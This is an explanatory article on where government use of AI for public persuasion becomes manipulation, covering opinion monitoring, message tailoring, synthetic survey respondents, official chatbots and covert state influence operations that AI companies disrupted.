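# Where Government Use of AI for Public Persuasion Becomes Manipulation

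## What counts as government persuasion, and what AI adds

Government persuasion is any attempt by a state to change what people believe or do by communicating with them. Most of it is open and routine, such as a leaflet about measles, a sign about seat belts or a reminder from the tax office. States also address the publics of other countries, sometimes under their own names and sometimes under invented ones. Governments now use artificial intelligence (AI) for this work and for much else. OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government* (2026) found AI in at least one area of government in 35 of 36 members of the OECD, an association of mostly wealthy democracies. Few people object to a state speaking to its citizens, and the dispute is about when this becomes manipulation. AI sharpens that dispute by making practical several techniques that used to take too much labour to try on a whole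 population.

### The main terms

Persuasion includes appeals to feeling as well as argument. A doctor who describes to a hesitant parent what measles can do to a small child is persuading.

Manipulation is influence that wrongs the person influenced. A ministry that spreads a false rumour of a vaccine shortage to get people queuing manipulates them. Few would defend this, but it is harder to explain why it is wrong and which milder cases are wrong for the same reason. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) places manipulation between rational persuasion, which offers reasons, and coercion, but finds no agreement on what makes influence manipulative. Some theorists define manipulation as influence that is hidden or bypasses a person's reasoning, others as trickery, and others as pressure, such as nagging and guilt trips.

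Theorists also disagree about whether the word "manipulation" should imply disapproval. *Manipulation in Politics* (Noggle, 2021) describes two options. Theorists can use the word as a neutral name for a technique and judge its use separately, or they can treat the common disapproval as part of what a theory has to explain. The definition above follows the second option, so calling a campaign manipulative is already an objection to it. The definition also excludes what Noggle calls situational manipulation, such as redrawing electoral districts, which changes an outcome without changing anybody's mind.

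Propaganda is organised messaging that aims to persuade a mass audience to support a cause, as the enlistment posters of the First World War did. The word comes from a body the Catholic Church set up in 1622 to spread the faith, and it acquired its negative connotations mostly in the twentieth century. Propaganda may be open or covert, true or false, so the label alone is not enough to judge a message.

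Andrić and Kasirzadeh (2023), in *Reconciling Governmental Use of Online Targeting With Democracy*, take their definition of "nudge" from the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who coined the term. A nudge is a change in how a choice is presented that predictably shifts behaviour without forbidding any option or changing the costs much. One example is a British tax letter with the line "most people pay their tax on time". A higher tobacco duty is not a nudge, because it works through the price. Nudging and persuading only partly overlap. The tax letter does both, but a clinic that books vaccination appointments for people in advance, which they must cancel if they don't want them, nudges with hardly any message.

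Tailoring means changing a message to suit a group or a person, as when a health service sends its reminders in Polish to Polish speakers. Health researchers use the word more narrowly. Rimer and Kreuter (2006), in *Advancing tailored health communication*, reserve it for messages to one person, based on an assessment of that person, and Smit, Linn and colleagues (2024) use "targeting" for messages that fit the shared traits of a subgroup. Official guidance mostly doesn't make this distinction and uses "tailored" for messages to whole segments of the public. When the audience is a single person, "personalisation" is the clearer word.

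"Influence operation" has a wide use and a narrow one. *What Makes an Influence Operation Malign?* (Yadav, Riedl and colleagues, 2023) applies the term to any organised attempt to move an audience towards a specific aim, such as a government polio drive. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) concerns only covert operations, which are deceptive attempts to sway opinion or politics by people who hide who they are or what they want. In the case it describes, operators who were very likely in Russia used ChatGPT to write posts promoting a supposed expert institute in Israel, whose website consisted largely of copied articles. In common usage, which falls between the two, the term means a coordinated effort, usually covert, to shift opinion or behaviour in a target public.

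### Why governments persuade

States persuade mostly where force would be expensive or would defeat its own purpose. A vaccination programme protects a community only if enough people turn up, and few governments want to use police to make them. Police can't watch every driver for phone use. A well-worded tax letter costs less than an audit, and a volunteer army depends on persuading people to enlist.

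Wartime governments have produced some of the most admired persuasion and some of the most discredited. Noggle argues that Churchill's speeches stirred emotion without manipulating anyone, and he thinks the same of public warnings about smoking or texting while driving. Yadav and colleagues discuss a discredited case, the period before the invasion of Iraq, when President George W. Bush and three senior officials asserted on at least 532 occasions that Saddam Hussein had or sought weapons of mass destruction or had ties to al-Qaeda.

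Good aims do not settle the matter either. Andrić and Kasirzadeh retell the story of Frederick the Great, who wanted Prussians to eat potatoes as a defence against famine. He praised the crop in public and set a guard around the royal potato fields to suggest that the potatoes were worth stealing. Prussians took to them and benefited, but it is still not obvious whether Frederick persuaded his subjects or tricked them.

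OASIS, the planning guide of Government Communications, the communications arm of the UK civil service, lists four reasons for government communication: changing behaviour for the good of society, helping public services run, explaining policy, and looking after the country's reputation, including in a crisis. Reputation differs from the other three because a campaign that flatters the country can easily flatter whoever is governing it. The guide also notes that communication can supply knowledge or motivation but cannot give people time or money. Where a lack of time or money is the obstacle, it advises officials to consider a change of policy.

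### Why a state is not just another advertiser

Citizens have reasons to hold a ministry to a stricter standard than an advertiser. Customers can shop elsewhere if an advertiser oversteps and annoys them, but citizens can't switch to another ministry.

The most obvious difference between a government and other persuaders is its coercive power. A state that sends a message about cybercrime can also make arrests. Andrić and Kasirzadeh describe a British prevention programme in which the National Crime Agency ran online adverts and also sent officers to the homes of young people it had picked out, to discuss their online behaviour with their parents. Even if the officers meant well, people read an advert differently when its sender can visit their home and talk to their parents. Another difference is that taxpayers fund the campaign whether or not they agree with it.

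Governments also hold personal data that ordinary advertisers don't have. People give the state their medical, immigration and welfare records because the law requires it or because they need the service. Collier, Flynn and colleagues (2022) found in *Influence government* that UK public bodies were combining operational data of this sort with the consumer profiles that online advertisers use.

The deepest difference is that a democratic government claims its authority from the consent of the people it governs, so it undermines that authority when it manipulates their choices. Noggle warns that a government may end up shaping public opinion when it should answer to it. This argument is strongest against campaigns about the government itself, its policies and its wars. It is weaker against a reminder to get a flu jab, because a government's mandate doesn't depend on how many people get one.

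Governments also have some reasons to persuade that companies lack. A company may keep quiet about a disease, but a health ministry that did so would be failing at its job, and an elected government has a mandate to pursue public aims, which no advertiser has. Foreign publics do not pay taxes to the state addressing them or vote for it, so its legitimacy does not depend on them. However, a covert campaign abroad can damage the consent on which another government rests.

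Most people remain sceptical of AI in the public sector, according to the OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector*. In its 2025 Trust Survey, the OECD asked people how likely government agencies were to meet six expectations when using AI, including better-tailored services and the protection of personal information.

### The five steps that AI now serves

A modern campaign runs through five steps: listening, sorting people into groups, writing variants, delivering them, and measuring the results in order to revise.

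Listening means finding out what people already think. Software collects public posts, consultation responses or helpline questions, and a model labels each by topic and attitude. This is usually called sentiment monitoring. For a vaccine, it might show that people in one district worry about side effects while people in another can't get time off work to get vaccinated.

Officials then divide the public into audiences. OASIS suggests doing this by age, income and place, and also by values, beliefs and attitudes. A government usually has people's ages and addresses on file, but to learn each person's values and attitudes, it often has to ask or infer them.

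Next, somebody writes a version of the message for each group. The campaign then sends these out through text messages, advertising platforms or a chatbot. Sending different messages to small groups picked out from data about them is called microtargeting. Finally, the campaign counts clicks, calls or bookings, drops what fails and begins again. OASIS tells officials to monitor results in real time and to spend 5 to 10 per cent of a paid campaign's resources on evaluation.

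These practices predate AI. Commercial marketers, for example, segmented the public by postcode long before chatbots existed. AI adds a single family of tools that can serve every step. A strategy from the UK's Government Communication Service (GCS) included plans for a digital tool for segmenting audiences, a private AI assistant for its communicators, and more personalisation through chatbots and the government's own data.

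Unlike the five steps, the official guide begins with a stage for setting objectives, and it requires officials to tie each one to a policy aim. AI can help with the rest of the work without anyone checking that link again. A system that revises messages to raise a number will keep doing so whether or not the number still measures progress toward the aim.

### What language models change

Large language models, AI systems trained on large amounts of text that can write and converse, alter this process in three places.

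One thing AI adds is the ability to draft many versions of a message quickly. Suppose a campaign has five groups, four common worries and six languages. That makes 120 messages, which would take a copywriter 60 working days at half a day each. A model can draft them all in minutes. Andrić and Kasirzadeh expected in 2023 that generative AI would make targeting faster and cheaper and improve its content. By October 2025, according to the UK Civil Service's *Government Communications scoop National AI Award* (2025), 6,500 government communicators were using an in-house AI tool called Assist, which saved the average user three and a half weeks a year. Faster drafting makes review the bottleneck, so an office that can produce 120 messages but read only 20 has to cut the number or send out text that no official has read.

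The second change is that AI can hold a conversation. Unlike a poster, a chatbot can respond to the worry a particular person has just typed, without needing a profile of them. It takes in the worry, writes a reply and delivers it in a single exchange that no journalist or neighbour sees. Developers can also make a model's replies more persuasive through post-training, the further training that shapes how it behaves. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) warns that people increasingly treat such systems as authorities on politics, so a malicious actor who gained control of them could quickly mount a mass campaign aimed at chosen groups.

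The third change is continuous revision. Advertisers have long tested two versions of a message and kept the one that worked better. A model can also use the results to write new versions, so people may read text in week six that nobody approved in week one. Unless the agency stores every version, auditors will have no complete record of what the government told people.

### One campaign in six versions

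An invented case helps to keep these differences apart. A health ministry wants more adults to take a safe and effective vaccine, and every factual claim it makes is true. It could run the campaign in any of these ways:

1. A signed, accurate advert that the ministry shows to everyone.
2. The same advert, shown mainly in areas where uptake is low.
3. Signed messages whose emotional appeal (fear for one reader, family duty for another) the ministry chooses from a personal profile it has inferred.
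4. An official chatbot that identifies itself as an AI, with no mention that the ministry has tuned it to raise uptake.
5. A signed advert that credits the minister with the programme, a few weeks before an election.
6. AI-run accounts that pose as neighbours and recommend the vaccine.

The facts are true and the vaccine works in all six cases, so neither lying nor harm to health can explain what is wrong with any of them. Hardly anyone would object to the advert for everyone, and few would defend the false neighbours. The chatbot is harder to judge because openness has several parts. Source disclosure means telling people who is speaking, aim disclosure means telling them what the speaker wants from them, and AI disclosure means telling them that a machine is producing the words. The chatbot's users get source and AI disclosure, but not aim disclosure.

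Yadav and colleagues argue that an acceptable influence operation must be open about its origins, accurate in its content and peaceful in what it asks people to do. The neighbours fail this test because they hide their origins. The profiled messages, the chatbot and the minister's advert seem to pass, since each has a visible sender, true content and a harmless request, yet these are the cases reasonable people would disagree about.

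Four views differ on where government persuasion becomes manipulation. The first holds that a government manipulates people when it hides that it is the speaker. This rules out messages that pretend to come from neighbours, but perhaps little else. The second objects to messages that work by getting around a person's reasoning, even if the government openly signs them. The third judges a message by its purpose and legal authority, so the same advert can be proper in an ordinary month and improper just before a vote. The fourth holds that the wrong begins before any message is sent, when a state profiles its citizens to find out what will persuade them.

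## How governments monitor opinion and tailor open campaigns

A government has to learn about its audience before it can tailor a message. It can run surveys and focus groups, which take time, or it can collect what people have already written and sort it with software. Health agencies, immigration officers and planners of public consultations now use versions of this process.

### From posts to alerts

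During the COVID-19 pandemic, the World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations health agency, built one of the best-documented systems, called Early AI-supported Response with Social Listening (EARS). *Using Machine Learning Technology (Early Artificial Intelligence–Supported Response With Social Listening Platform)* (White, Gombert and colleagues, 2023) describes how it worked from December 2020 to February 2022.

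EARS collected public posts every day, mostly from Twitter but also from public Facebook pages, news comments, blogs and forums such as Mumsnet. For each of 30 countries, it searched for COVID-19 terms and kept only posts that carried location data. It excluded retweets so that one viral post would not dominate the data. In total, it collected 215 million posts.

Software then sorted the posts by topic. Health experts had drawn up 41 categories, among them "Immunity", "Pandemic Fatigue" and "Modes of Transmission", and chosen keywords for each. The program linked posts that used similar words and extended each label from the obvious cases to the posts linked to them. This let it handle posts that a plain keyword search would misfile. For example, one person wrote about mentioning a sore throat to a workmate, who said to take a test. A keyword search filed the post under testing, while EARS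 filed it under symptoms. About two-thirds of all posts fitted no category, and the system discarded them as noise. Other classifiers estimated whether the author was an organisation, a man or a woman, and whether the post asked a genuine question.

To identify what a writer thinks, a system needs labels for stance and emotion as well as topic. In the post "I'm terrified Mum will catch this before her jab", the topic is vaccination, the stance is in favour, and the emotion is fear. A simple positive-or-negative scorer would probably mark the post negative, and an official skimming the totals might count it as opposition to vaccination.

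Bergmanis-Korāts, Bertolin and colleagues (2024) ran into this problem at a NATO-linked research centre in Riga, in work published as *AI in Support of StratCom Capabilities*. They scored 1.5 million posts from the first four weeks of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine for sentiment. Between 54 and 59 per cent were negative under each of the hashtags for Ukraine, Russia and NATO, so the scores gave almost no indication of which side people supported. They then measured attitudes towards a named target instead. In a sample of about a million documents, roughly 73,000 were positive towards Vladimir Putin, and the negative ones peaked at the start of the war and fell steeply by May 2022. They also had GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, score some 1,500 news articles from −1 to 1 for their attitude to Latvia, NATO, Ukraine and Russia.

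The next job is counting. Each week EARS compared the number of posts in a category with the average for the previous four weeks:

velocity = (this week's posts − four-week average) ÷ four-week average

If a category averages 2,000 posts and this week brings 2,400, its velocity is 20 per cent. EARS raised an alert at 15 per cent, a threshold its designers took from analysts' experience. Counting men's and women's posts separately, the average UK category set off about 27 alerts over the period. That is more than 15 a week across 41 categories, and an analyst still had to work out which ones mattered.

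WHO intended the alerts to help health authorities spot rising topics and "information voids", questions that many people ask and few reliable sources answer, and then "saturate online conversations with high-quality health information". *Infodemic Signal Detection During the COVID-19 Pandemic* describes WHO's earlier method, which used weekly volume, velocity and the presence of questions to find the same voids in English and French.

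### How often the labels are wrong

Reviewers labelled 3,888 posts by hand to check EARS. In English, 67.5 per cent of the posts that the system put in a category belonged there (its precision), and it found 81.6 per cent of the posts that did belong (its recall). In Spanish, precision was 45.3 per cent and recall was 64.8 per cent, so more than half of the Spanish posts in a typical category did not belong there. Keyword search did worse in both languages.

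Precision also depends on how rare an opinion is. Suppose a ministry wants to find people who fear that a vaccine causes infertility, and 200 of the 10,000 vaccine posts in a week express that fear. If the ministry's classifier catches 80 per cent of those 200 posts and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest, it flags 650 posts, of which only 160 express the fear.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
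|---|---|---|---|
| Posts that express the fear | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Other posts | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| All posts | 650 | 9,350 | 10,000 |

Three out of four flagged posts are false alarms. Suppose a comedian mocks the rumour the following week, and 2,000 extra people post sarcastic jokes about it. If the classifier flags a tenth of the jokes as sincere, the flagged count rises from 650 to 850. That 31 per cent increase is twice the rise required for an EARS alert, even though nobody has become more afraid. A ministry that responds with a public rebuttal may introduce the rumour to people who had never heard it.

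Dialect causes a subtler error that affects some groups more than others. White and colleagues note that monitoring tools work best in English and often miss local references and minority ways of speaking. If the ministry's classifier wrongly flags 15 per cent of posts in one dialect as fearful, compared with 5 per cent of other posts, speakers of that dialect will look unusually fearful. The ministry may then send them reassurance about a worry most of them don't have.

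Even if every post were labelled correctly, the results would cover only those who post. Twitter supplied 93 per cent of the EARS data. Among UK posts where the system could guess the author's gender, men wrote about 61 per cent, which is close to their share of UK social media users but well above their share of the population. In Mexico, organisations wrote almost half of the posts. Automated accounts distort the results further, because one operator can appear to be many people. Collecting more posts of the same kind would not correct these problems.

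Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues also worry that spending on AI tools may leave agencies less money for interviews and focus groups. Critics have faulted some past military influence campaigns for relying too much on dashboards and too little on human contact.

### Who is listening, and what happens next

WHO published EARS results only as anonymous totals and gave its staff and selected partners a more detailed dashboard, which was also anonymised. Marketing tools often identify individuals to target them, which White and colleagues say can conflict with public health privacy principles. Researchers have since applied the same topic-based approach to mpox.

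Other governments have used monitoring to look for falsehoods, critics or threats. In 2019 the UK culture department set up a Counter Disinformation Unit, which looked for false claims about subjects such as COVID-19 and could refer posts to social media platforms. In January 2023 the campaign group Big Brother Watch published records showing that government units had also logged criticism of pandemic policy by members of parliament, journalists and academics. Ministers replied that the unit tracked themes, not individuals. The government later renamed the unit the National Security Online Information Team.

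China monitors opinion on a far larger scale. State media reported in 2013 that about two million people worked as public opinion analysts, reading microblogs and compiling reports for decision-makers. The Washington Post reviewed tender documents and contracts for more than 300 projects and reported at the end of 2021 that Chinese agencies were also buying software to collect data on foreign targets from Twitter and Facebook. Such documents are better evidence of what an agency ordered than of how well the software worked.

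By December 2025, US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had published a request for information about round-the-clock social media monitoring by contractors, according to Techdirt's *How ICE's Plan To Monitor Social Media Threatens Not Just Privacy* (2025). Such a request only asks companies what they could supply. A year later, the Christian Science Monitor and researchers at the University of California, Berkeley reported on ICE's planning documents. *ICE Deploying Tech to Monitor Social Media Constantly* (Wilkins, 2026) summarises their finding that ICE sought contractors to write daily reports on "negative references to ICE", with the stated aim of spotting threats to its work. *UC Berkeley Investigation Finds ICE Plans to Monitor Social Media Users* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that profiles of people could include their locations and deleted messages. The documents are clearer evidence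 of what ICE wanted than of what any contractor has delivered, although Wilkins's headline says ICE is "deploying" the technology.

Jeramie Scott of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US advocacy group, argues in EPIC's *Inside ICE’s plan to monitor ‘all social media activities’* that ICE appears to be using threats as an excuse to pursue people who say things it dislikes. False alarms do more harm here than in a health campaign, because an enforcement agency that misreads a sarcastic post may open a file on the person who wrote it, while a health ministry may only send out an unneeded leaflet.

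Public consultations differ because people choose to write to the government. Officials have always had to summarise the replies, and language models now do some of that work. According to the Institute for Government, a British think tank, the UK government says its Consult tool groups and summarises responses.

Weinberg (2026), in *California Sees Ways AI Can Support Policymaking*, describes two uses of AI by Engaged California, a state programme for gathering public views. After the Los Angeles wildfires of early 2025, the programme analysed more than a thousand detailed responses from residents and identified shared concerns about housing and insurance. It then asked public employees how to make government more efficient, and linked each recommendation to the comments it was based on so that officials could check the summary against the originals. Weinberg's institute, Carnegie California,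 helped to develop the approach, so he is not a neutral judge of it.

Those links matter because officials see only what a summary includes. If 900 residents ask for faster rebuilding permits and 30 ask for homes that wheelchair users can enter, a list of the main themes could easily leave out the second request. Reboot Democracy's *Democracy's Compression Problem* therefore proposes that people be able to trace a summary back to the evidence and contest how it represents them.

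Consultations are also easy to flood. Weinberg reports that at least 20,000 AI-generated comments reached Southern California's air pollution authority and appear to have contributed to its decision to drop a plan to phase out gas appliances. A state bill, SB 1159, would specify that an AI system is not a "member of the public" under open-meetings and public-records laws. Enforcing it would still require a way to tell which comments humans wrote.

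### Testing messages on simulated citizens

Officials can now also test a draft message on citizens simulated by a language model. They describe a person to the model, perhaps a 45-year-old shopkeeper with two children, and ask how that person would react. Researchers call these simulated people synthetic respondents or silicon samples. According to *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026), the idea became popular after Argyle and colleagues showed that a model prompted with demographic descriptions could reproduce broad patterns in US political surveys.

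GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency, has built such a tool, called Echo. The agency's *Before It Goes Public* uses a British example to explain the problem Echo addresses. In January 2021 the UK government withdrew a "stay home" poster within days because its drawings showed women teaching, cleaning and looking after children while the only man sat on a sofa. The officials had been thinking about the virus and hadn't seen the picture as the public would.

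Officers paste a draft into Echo, and several AI personas based on real focus group transcripts respond. The team tried it on an announcement of $2 billion in extra support for lower-paid workers' wages. A small-business owner persona complained about costs and regulation, and a critical intellectual persona asked what would change once the three years of funding ended. Better wording might answer the complaint, but the question concerns the policy itself. GovTech Singapore tells officers to treat the reactions as "hypotheses, not conclusions" and to take them into focus groups with real people.

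The evidence so far supports that caution. The Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, compared synthetic samples with its own surveys. Smith's *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (2026) reports that the simulated respondents tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and to make some opinions look almost universal. A companion piece, Smith's *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, adds that errors were especially large for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. Accuracy also varied between groups in Singapore. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) cites work by Tan and colleagues in which simulations were most accurate for young, male, Chinese and Christian personas and much less accurate for Malay respondents aged 35 to 44.

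Simulations that exaggerate differences between groups are a particular danger for tailoring. Suppose 55 per cent of one community and 45 per cent of another like a message, but the simulation puts the figures at 80 and 20. Officials would write two messages when one would have been enough, and each community would get a version aimed at its stereotype. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026) also raises the concern that synthetic samples can flatten or caricature identity groups.

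How much this matters depends on what officials do with the answers. *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (2026), part of a research programme that a synthetic-survey company helps to run, distinguishes between using simulations to explore ideas, to stand in for a human sample, and to predict how a population will respond. Echo is meant for exploring ideas, the least demanding of these uses. Prediction is the most demanding, and the paper notes that a match with survey answers can't show that a simulation predicts what people will do.

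Vendors make larger promises. The British company Electric Twin says its models are 96 per cent accurate and 100,000 times faster than traditional surveys, according to Government Transformation's *Permission to go*. The accuracy figure is hard to interpret without knowing which questions and groups it covers. *Permission to go* describes UK government use only as hypothetical. A favourable study of synthetic respondents received money from Electric Twin, and CMOtech UK reports that both authors own shares in the company.

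Some critics would object even to an accurate simulation, because simulated citizens can't complain, organise, or raise issues officials never asked about, as people who answer a consultation can. eWEEK's *The Quiet Rise of Synthetic Public Opinion in Government* (2025) warns that cheap synthetic input could crowd out slower forms of public engagement, particularly when budgets are tight. It describes a test by the Collective Intelligence Project that checks whether a model can reproduce the whole spread of a group's opinions, including minority views. However, there is no agreed standard for how accurate a simulation must be.

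### Drafting, translating and placing messages

The UK's Assist, a chatbot for government communicators, is an open, documented case of AI in the writing stage. The public never talks to it. Cabinet Office's *Assist*, an official transparency record, describes more than 50 ready-made prompts for common jobs such as planning a campaign or producing a first draft. As of October 2025, the tool ran on Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Users can also have it consult a small library of official documents, which contains guidance on accessibility, behaviour change and evaluation, as well as the Plan for Change, the government's policy programme.

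Assist tailors whatever the officer asks it to. In its 2024 strategy, GCS hoped to add the government's own audience data, but the 2025 record lists no such data in the library. Officers can upload documents, so they may still add audience research that way. Officers must complete a training course before getting access, and the officer who requests a draft is responsible for checking it and for how it is used. The government's generative AI policy also requires human oversight of anything that reaches the public.

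The Civil Service reports 6,500 users, but the Cabinet Office record gives this as the number of people with access, who may not all use the tool. Government Communications' *Supporting communicators with generative AI* does say that communicators in hundreds of departments and organisations use it every day. The Cabinet Office estimates that the tool saves an average of about three hours a week, in line with the Civil Service's yearly figure. The Cabinet Office's evidence came from surveys, interviews, focus groups and usability sessions, so its estimate probably reflects users' own estimates. The figure also doesn't measure whether the messages improved.

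Translation is the simplest form of tailoring. It requires knowing only a person's language, and it can determine whether they understand a health message. GCS sees generative AI as a way to write in many languages and adapt to cultural nuances, but someone who knows the language still has to check the result. In early 2021, the Virginia Department of Health relied on automatic translation for its website, and the Spanish version said the COVID-19 vaccine was not necessary where the English said it was not mandatory.

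Governments can tailor where a message appears without changing its words. Every Mind Matters, a mental health campaign in England, used AI to find its audience through the language people use. People wrote the content with members of the audience, and software chose where it appeared. GCS credits the campaign with a 27 per cent rise in 18- to 34-year-olds who felt able to reframe unhelpful thoughts, but mentions no comparison group, so other causes may explain part of the rise. Other departments planned to use the same technology for subjects such as smoking. UK crime-prevention adverts have used much more detailed targeting.

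GCS describes five levels of personalisation. At the first, everyone gets the same message. The second uses a person's name or birthday, the third uses the traits of a segment such as an age group or region, and the fourth uses the behaviour of a small group. At the fifth, the government tailors a message to one person based on their dealings with its services. GCS says the right level depends on the message, the audience and the ethics of the approach.

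### Official chatbots

A chatbot can tailor messages to an individual without a stored profile. The UK has put AI chatbots on the websites of public sector recruitment campaigns, where applicants can ask candid questions about whether a job would suit them. GCS reports that the bots cut the load on call centres by 40 per cent. In 2024 it planned to evaluate them further and extend them if they proved useful, but warned that chatbots might be inappropriate for some health topics.

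In March 2020 the World Health Organization launched a WhatsApp service on COVID-19 that worked like a telephone menu. Users picked a topic and got a fixed text, so the only tailoring was the choice of topic, and staff could check every answer in advance.

S.A.R.A.H., an animated assistant that WHO launched as a prototype in April 2024, runs on a language model, speaks eight languages and answers questions about subjects such as diet, smoking and stress. It generates each reply to fit what the user has just said, so no person can approve it in advance. WHO warned that the answers might not always be accurate. Bloomberg reported that month that S.A.R.A.H. had described an Alzheimer's drug as still in trials, although US regulators had approved it the year before.

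## How states run covert influence operations with AI

Ministries that use Assist or S.A.R.A.H. publish the results under their own names, but other state bodies use much the same technology to pose as people and institutions that do not exist. Most public knowledge of these operations comes from AI companies that caught the operators using their models, and the rest comes from journalists, researchers and leaked documents.

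AI companies can read the prompts sent to their chatbots, so they sometimes catch a campaign while the operators are still planning it, but they see much less of what follows. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, explains in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) that it loses sight of an operation once it goes live and then has to rely on outside research. No company can monitor an operator who downloads a model and runs it privately. The published cases therefore overrepresent operators who chose American chatbots, and they can't be used to estimate how common such operations are.

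### Two Chinese campaigns about American technology

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) covers two groups of ChatGPT accounts that the company banned, both probably run from China. This is one of the most closely described cases of 2026 and one of the least successful.

The people behind the first group probably worked on the social media team of a private Chinese technology company whose clients included provincial governments. They wrote their prompts in Chinese and asked for comments in the voices of Americans from various backgrounds. The comments argued that data centres and AI were raising electricity demand and that ordinary households were paying for it. Some cartoons were about a grid operator's capacity auction, which sets what power suppliers earn for promising to be available. The operators based these cartoons on reporting by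 a real regional newspaper, and accounts on X posted the material beside links to genuine news stories.

Many Americans have the same worry about their bills, and OpenAI calls the debate legitimate. The clearest deception was about who was speaking and why, because a reader could take these comments for complaints from fellow customers. Exposing such a campaign also has a downside, because anyone who dislikes a real protest against a data centre can now dismiss it as Chinese. OpenAI has an interest in this debate, since it depends on data centres and was itself a target.

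The same group targeted Chinese people abroad. It asked ChatGPT for insults aimed at Li Ying, a dissident known online as Teacher Li, but ChatGPT refused to write personal attacks on him. The group also posed as Chinese immigrants in the United States, including students, mothers and investors, to urge a former Chinese police officer living there to talk about America's failures.

The second group produced short comments and cartoons about tariffs, rare earths and 5G, on the theme that Washington wanted to dominate world technology. The operators asked for cartoons that included President Trump but not China's leader, Xi Jinping. Their vocabulary resembled that of China's public security system, and one of them called the accounts a "water army", a Chinese term for coordinated accounts that flood a platform. OpenAI could not tie them to a particular institution. X accounts that probably belonged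 to the same network also spread a false story that ChatGPT users' data had been compromised.

This group also asked ChatGPT to propose a system for monitoring online opinion that would automatically collect "harmful" posts by "key persons", store logs, analyse videos in bulk and send out risk alerts. ChatGPT replied with about 500 words of general advice on storing and managing data, but none on collecting it. The proposed steps are close to those of WHO's EARS, except that this system would have started from particular people. The same users also sought risk assessments about protests and petitioners, so their work combined monitoring the public with impersonating it.

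Most of the posts OpenAI found drew little or no engagement, and the company placed the activity in Category One of the Breakout Scale.

### How researchers grade reach

The usual way to compare these campaigns is the Breakout Scale, which Anthropic credits to the Brookings Institution, a US think tank. It has six levels, and an operation moves up as its material spreads between platforms and then beyond the operators' own accounts.

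| Category | What researchers have seen |
|---|---|
| One | Activity on one platform, with no spread beyond it |
| Two | Activity on several platforms, with no spread to real audiences |
| Three | Several platforms, with some signs of real audiences |
| Four | Established media carry the material |
| Five | Prominent people amplify it |
| Six | It leads to a policy response or a call for violence |

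Graders do not always apply the levels consistently. Anthropic put a Bangladeshi fake-news operation in Category Three because matching videos appeared on several platforms, although it found no evidence of an audience beyond the accounts that posted them. Grades can also look too high in hindsight. In 2024 OpenAI placed a campaign it tied to the site Newstop Africa in Category Three, largely because of its apparent partnerships with other organisations. When OpenAI checked again in 2025, the site's X account had 172 followers and no post with more than four retweets. Its most popular video had 63,300 views, but OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had shared it or that the press had cited it.

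Even a sound grade measures exposure, not influence. Suppose 100,000 people see a false story about a minister. If 60,000 of them already disliked the minister, 30,000 scroll past and 9,000 don't believe it, the story may have persuaded only 1,000. A story that 5,000 undecided voters saw and believed would have had more influence but would probably get a lower grade.

A campaign can even get a high grade when it fails to convince people. A forged document that provokes an official denial has spread far, but many people may first hear of it as a forgery. A campaign at the bottom of the scale, with almost no readers, can still do serious harm if it aims to harass one dissident, who will read the messages even if nobody else does.

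In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) accepts that AI can increase both the quantity and the quality of foreign influence campaigns, but treats their effect on public opinion as an open question. Experiments can measure how a single message affects a reader, but a live campaign's effect is harder to measure because it has no comparison group.

### Borrowed names and real outlets

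OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, from October 2026, describes two campaigns that found real audiences. One was Russian and ran a body in Latin America called the Social Research Center, which claimed to study the region's Indian diaspora. According to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026), the campaign's main aim was to damage Ukraine's reputation, and some of the work appeared designed to sway politics in countries such as Argentina and Bolivia. The evidence pointed to Politology, an organisation that journalists have described as a successor to the influence network of the late Wagner Group leader Yevgeny Prigozhin.

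The operators appear to have controlled the centre through an invented persona. They recruited local people, who did their research in good faith and apparently did not know they worked for Russians. These employees seem to have produced most of the centre's original content. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) quotes OpenAI calling the centre the most complex front the company had disrupted in two and a half years.

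The operators also claimed that in May 2026 they had emailed schools in Peru, posing as Lima's regional education authority, and told them to hold events about Ukraine that mentioned Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose memory divides Ukrainians and Poles. Matching stories appeared in the Peruvian and Polish press, some with a reaction from a Polish member of the European Parliament. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), OpenAI graded the operation Category Five, the first it had disrupted at that level, and found that the operators took credit for events they had nothing to do with. Their own reports are therefore poor evidence of success.

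None of the five operations in OpenAI's *Threat Intel Report* (2024) scored above Category Two. A Russian operation scored higher two years later, but AI explains little of the difference. The Russians used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to an unknown superior, and also to draft some fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. The operation used a false email, a plausible institute and unwitting staff, all of which would have been possible in 2010.

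The other campaign came from Iran. Its operators invented seven journalists, supposedly from Western countries, and used ChatGPT to polish their articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran and to write pitches to editors. OpenAI found almost 100 articles under these names in roughly a dozen outlets, one with nearly two million Facebook followers. The articles reached Category Four. The operators also generated batches of social media comments, which drew few views and reached only Category Two. OpenAI thought the work looked like a commercial firm's campaign for hire and could not identify the people responsible, so the Iranian state's role remains unproven.

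Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI sees the same pattern in the 30 covert operations it has exposed, with those that get into real media outlets tending to spread further than those that rely on fake accounts. Anthropic's cases fit this pattern. In one, a Russian-speaking operator in the Central African Republic used Claude to help run a local radio station's pro-Russian and anti-French output. Anthropic traced the operator to the same Politology. The station broadcasts every day, and the operation reached Category Four. Anthropic found that operations reached the widest real audiences when state media distributed them.

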